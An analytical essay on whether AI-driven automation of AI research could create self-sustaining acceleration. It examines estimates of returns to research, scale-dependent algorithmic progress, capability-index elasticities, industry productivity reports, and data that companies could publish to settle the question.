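| More efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves them further | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger hardware to try ideas on | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

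Forethought's first adjustment doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The fourth multiplies r by 9/16, based on two estimates of efficiency gains in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every nine months by one estimate and every 16 months by the other, which was based only on the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Each adjustment is reasonable, but none has strong evidence behind it.

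Newer estimates of the rate of progress in language models differ. Among those that Cunningham and colleagues collect, Anson Ho and co-authors (2024) found that pretraining algorithms improve threefold a year. Parker Whitfill and co-authors (2025) put the figure at 3.5 for everything that goes into a model, including post-training, and Ho (2026) puts it at ten. If research input triples every year, these rates imply r values of 1, 1.1 and 2.1.

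The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A broader definition of software includes more improvements, and post-training has become much more important since 2023. But the estimates of 3.5 and ten both cover the whole process, so scope doesn't explain the gap between them. Companies have published little about the training compute of models released since 2024, and without that data nobody can tell how much of a new model's ability comes from better algorithms.

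### Progress that depends on scale

A single yearly figure for algorithmic progress assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to account for an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

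They first replaced the components of a small modern language model with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute each resulting model needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the modern components were 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard type of neural network before 2017, less than the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains would give. Other people's estimates add a factor of about ten for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and models that use only part of the network at a time. This brings the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

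Most of the missing progress appeared when they trained models of different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage grows with scale. The other important change was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, which also saves more in larger runs. Extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, the gains are:

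| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Everything that works equally well at any scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

That is a factor of 2.1 a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2.5 from the same work, and 1.5 for small training runs. At a small scale of $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold over the whole period, less than the gain from better hardware.

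The extrapolation is long because the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as large Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. There is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the factor of 352 is much less certain.

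When the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose companies discover nothing new after 2023 and only train larger versions of that year's best design. Their algorithms would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM trained with the same compute, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

The 63% comes entirely from bigger training runs. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, efficiency relative to an LSTM rises roughly as compute to the power 0.35, so each tenfold increase in compute more than doubles this relative efficiency. If compute stopped growing, this part of measured progress would stop immediately, however many researchers were working on it.

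An r estimated from the historical record is therefore probably too high for a software-only loop. Forethought multiplies r by 9/16 to allow for this, but the data would justify a larger reduction. On a logarithmic scale, the 20-fold gain at $10^{16}$ operations is only 37% of the 3,360-fold gain at 2023 levels. Replacing 9/16 with 37%, and keeping the other adjustments in proportion, lowers the final r from 1.2 to about 0.8.

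That cut is likely to be too large, though. A company that stopped buying chips would still have a frontier data centre, where it could use every large-scale improvement found so far. Cunningham and colleagues show what would limit it in an extreme case:

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T,$$

where C is capability and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it to a million then adds nothing until the company has more chips.

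They also give a reason to think such a limit might be less strict in practice. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because training runs kept growing, so they had little reason to look for others. If the stock of chips were fixed, people or AI systems could search for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. There is no data for estimating how many of these algorithms exist, because leading companies have never had to work for long without more compute.

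### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues use the available estimates to check whether AI progress already meets their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is that the product of three elasticities exceeds 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

The estimate of r, the return to research, assumes that efficiency triples every year. Staff and experimental compute have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. Because these two inputs grow at roughly the same rate, the estimate doesn't depend on how a company divides its money between them.

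The effect of better algorithms on capability is estimated from existing models, whose scores rise by about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, or 6.5 points for each factor of $e$ (about 2.7). The calculation assumes that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score as much as doubling its compute. This assumption is doubtful because the gains from better algorithms depend on scale.

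If ε is the proportional increase in research effort per ECI point, the condition becomes

$$r\times 6.5\times\varepsilon>1.$$

With r = 1, ε has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. At that threshold, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points, which raises research effort by 1%, just enough to support another 1% gain in efficiency.

Nobody has measured ε directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the coding agent Claude Code. Studies at that time hadn't established that AI sped up engineering. In its report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says its technical staff felt about four times as productive with AI. If effort rose fourfold over 16 points, ε is (ln 4)/16, or about 9%, so the loop isn't self-sustaining.

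The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The next table, which is not from the paper, repeats the calculation with the rival figures, with research input still growing threefold a year. The last column gives the smallest increase in research effort over 16 points that would be enough.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | r | Threshold per ECI point | Increase needed over 16 points |
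|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% | 790-fold |
| 2.1 times | 0.68 | 23% | 38-fold |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% | 8.7-fold |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2-fold |

With tenfold progress, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a fourfold increase is enough to meet it. If the real increase were only twofold, ε would be about 4%, which is below the threshold in every row.

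The tenfold case also assumes that research input didn't speed up along with progress. Suppose AI labour makes up a tenth of research spending and grew a hundredfold in a year, while the other inputs tripled. Research input overall then grew 4.3-fold, which raises the threshold back to about 10%, and 9% again falls short of it.

The estimate of 9% is at least as uncertain as the threshold, with errors in both directions. Three of them probably make it too high. First, people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the survey respondents did so. Second, the fourfold figure refers to people's own work, which is only part of research. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, making it four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of 1.6, and ε is only about 3%. Third, the survey is from the report on Mythos Preview, but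 the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher, the fourfold increase corresponds to a gain of more than 16 points, which would make ε lower.

However, 9% is an average over 16 points, and acceleration depends on the effect of the next point. AI helps more with research as it gets better, so ε has probably been rising. The average would still be 9% if the first ten points had made research only 1.5 times as productive and the last six accounted for the rest of the gain, but ε over those six would be 16%, just above the standard threshold.

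A second way to estimate ε doesn't use surveys. Older studies of the trade-off between training and running a model imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI labour. Multiplying this figure by AI labour's share of research spending gives ε, if companies buy their inputs efficiently. If a point is worth 30% more labour, AI labour would have to take up about half of research spending for ε to reach the 15% threshold, or about a quarter to reach 7%. If a point is worth only 15%, ε would barely reach 15% even if all research spending went to AI labour. No company has published this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

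Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in their note for METR and describe it as a first draft. They think the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Has progress sped up?

If the feedback were already strong, capability should be rising faster and faster. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Its September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024. So growth clearly sped up once, around the time companies began to train models to reason at length, and has been fairly steady since.

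Ordinary growth in inputs is enough to explain this rate. At 6.5 points for each factor of $e$, 15 points a year corresponds to a tenfold annual rise in effective compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and adding threefold annual algorithmic progress would give 16 to 18 points a year. Tenfold algorithmic progress would give about 24, unless training compute had nearly stopped growing. This is some evidence against the tenfold figure for algorithmic progress, or at least against using it with an elasticity of 6.5.

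Steady overall growth is weaker evidence against feedback, because AI might already be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as in the growth of training compute.

Reports from inside the companies suggest a larger change. Anthropic says that the amount of code each of its engineers merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When it compared AI with its own researchers at making research decisions, Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers half of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. By contrast, technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, since an AI system can easily write more than a task needs.

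OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research compute that goes to coding by AI is harder to dismiss, because it reflects what the company was willing to pay for. But we can't tell from it how large that share is now. The share can't have started above 1%, but it could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. In the cost-share calculation, only the second case would bring ε near the threshold.

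In July 2026, METR compared how well agents and people could speed up the training of a small language model for a given amount of spending. It estimated that human work cost about $2,500 per 1% speed-up. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This fits the apple-picking model and suggests that ε falls quickly as a company runs more agents of the same kind, which would weaken the feedback loop. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and the program had already been heavily studied, so the result may not apply to newer problems where people haven't yet found the easy improvements.

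In August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, experts gave a 20% probability that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with a strong record gave 8%.

### What AI companies could measure

Most of this uncertainty is about numbers that AI companies have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues list the ones that would help most and that companies could share without giving away their methods.

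| Measurement | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training | The rate of algorithmic progress |
| Efficiency of the same algorithms at several scales | How much progress would continue on fixed compute |
| Staff numbers, with researchers separate from engineers | Growth of research input |
| Compute for experiments, by research area and over time | Growth of research input, and how far experiments limit it |
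| Compute for AI that does research work | AI labour's share of spending, and so ε |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | A check on the growth of research input |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How much AI contributes on its own |
| Results of agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems, at several budgets | How quickly returns to AI labour fall |
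| Randomised trials of more capable models | ε itself |

The price index matters because compute gets cheaper every year while researchers' salaries don't fall. A company that doubles its budget might buy three times as much research input if it spends the money on chips, or less than twice as much if it spends it on salaries.

A randomised trial would come closest to settling the question. If half the teams at a company used the newest model and the rest used one that scored a single point lower, the two values of ε would imply productivity gains of 9% and 15%, and distinguishing between them would take a great many teams. If the models were ten points apart, the teams with the newest model would be 2.4 or 4.7 times as productive as the rest. A much smaller trial could detect that difference, provided that it measured progress on real research rather than lines of code.
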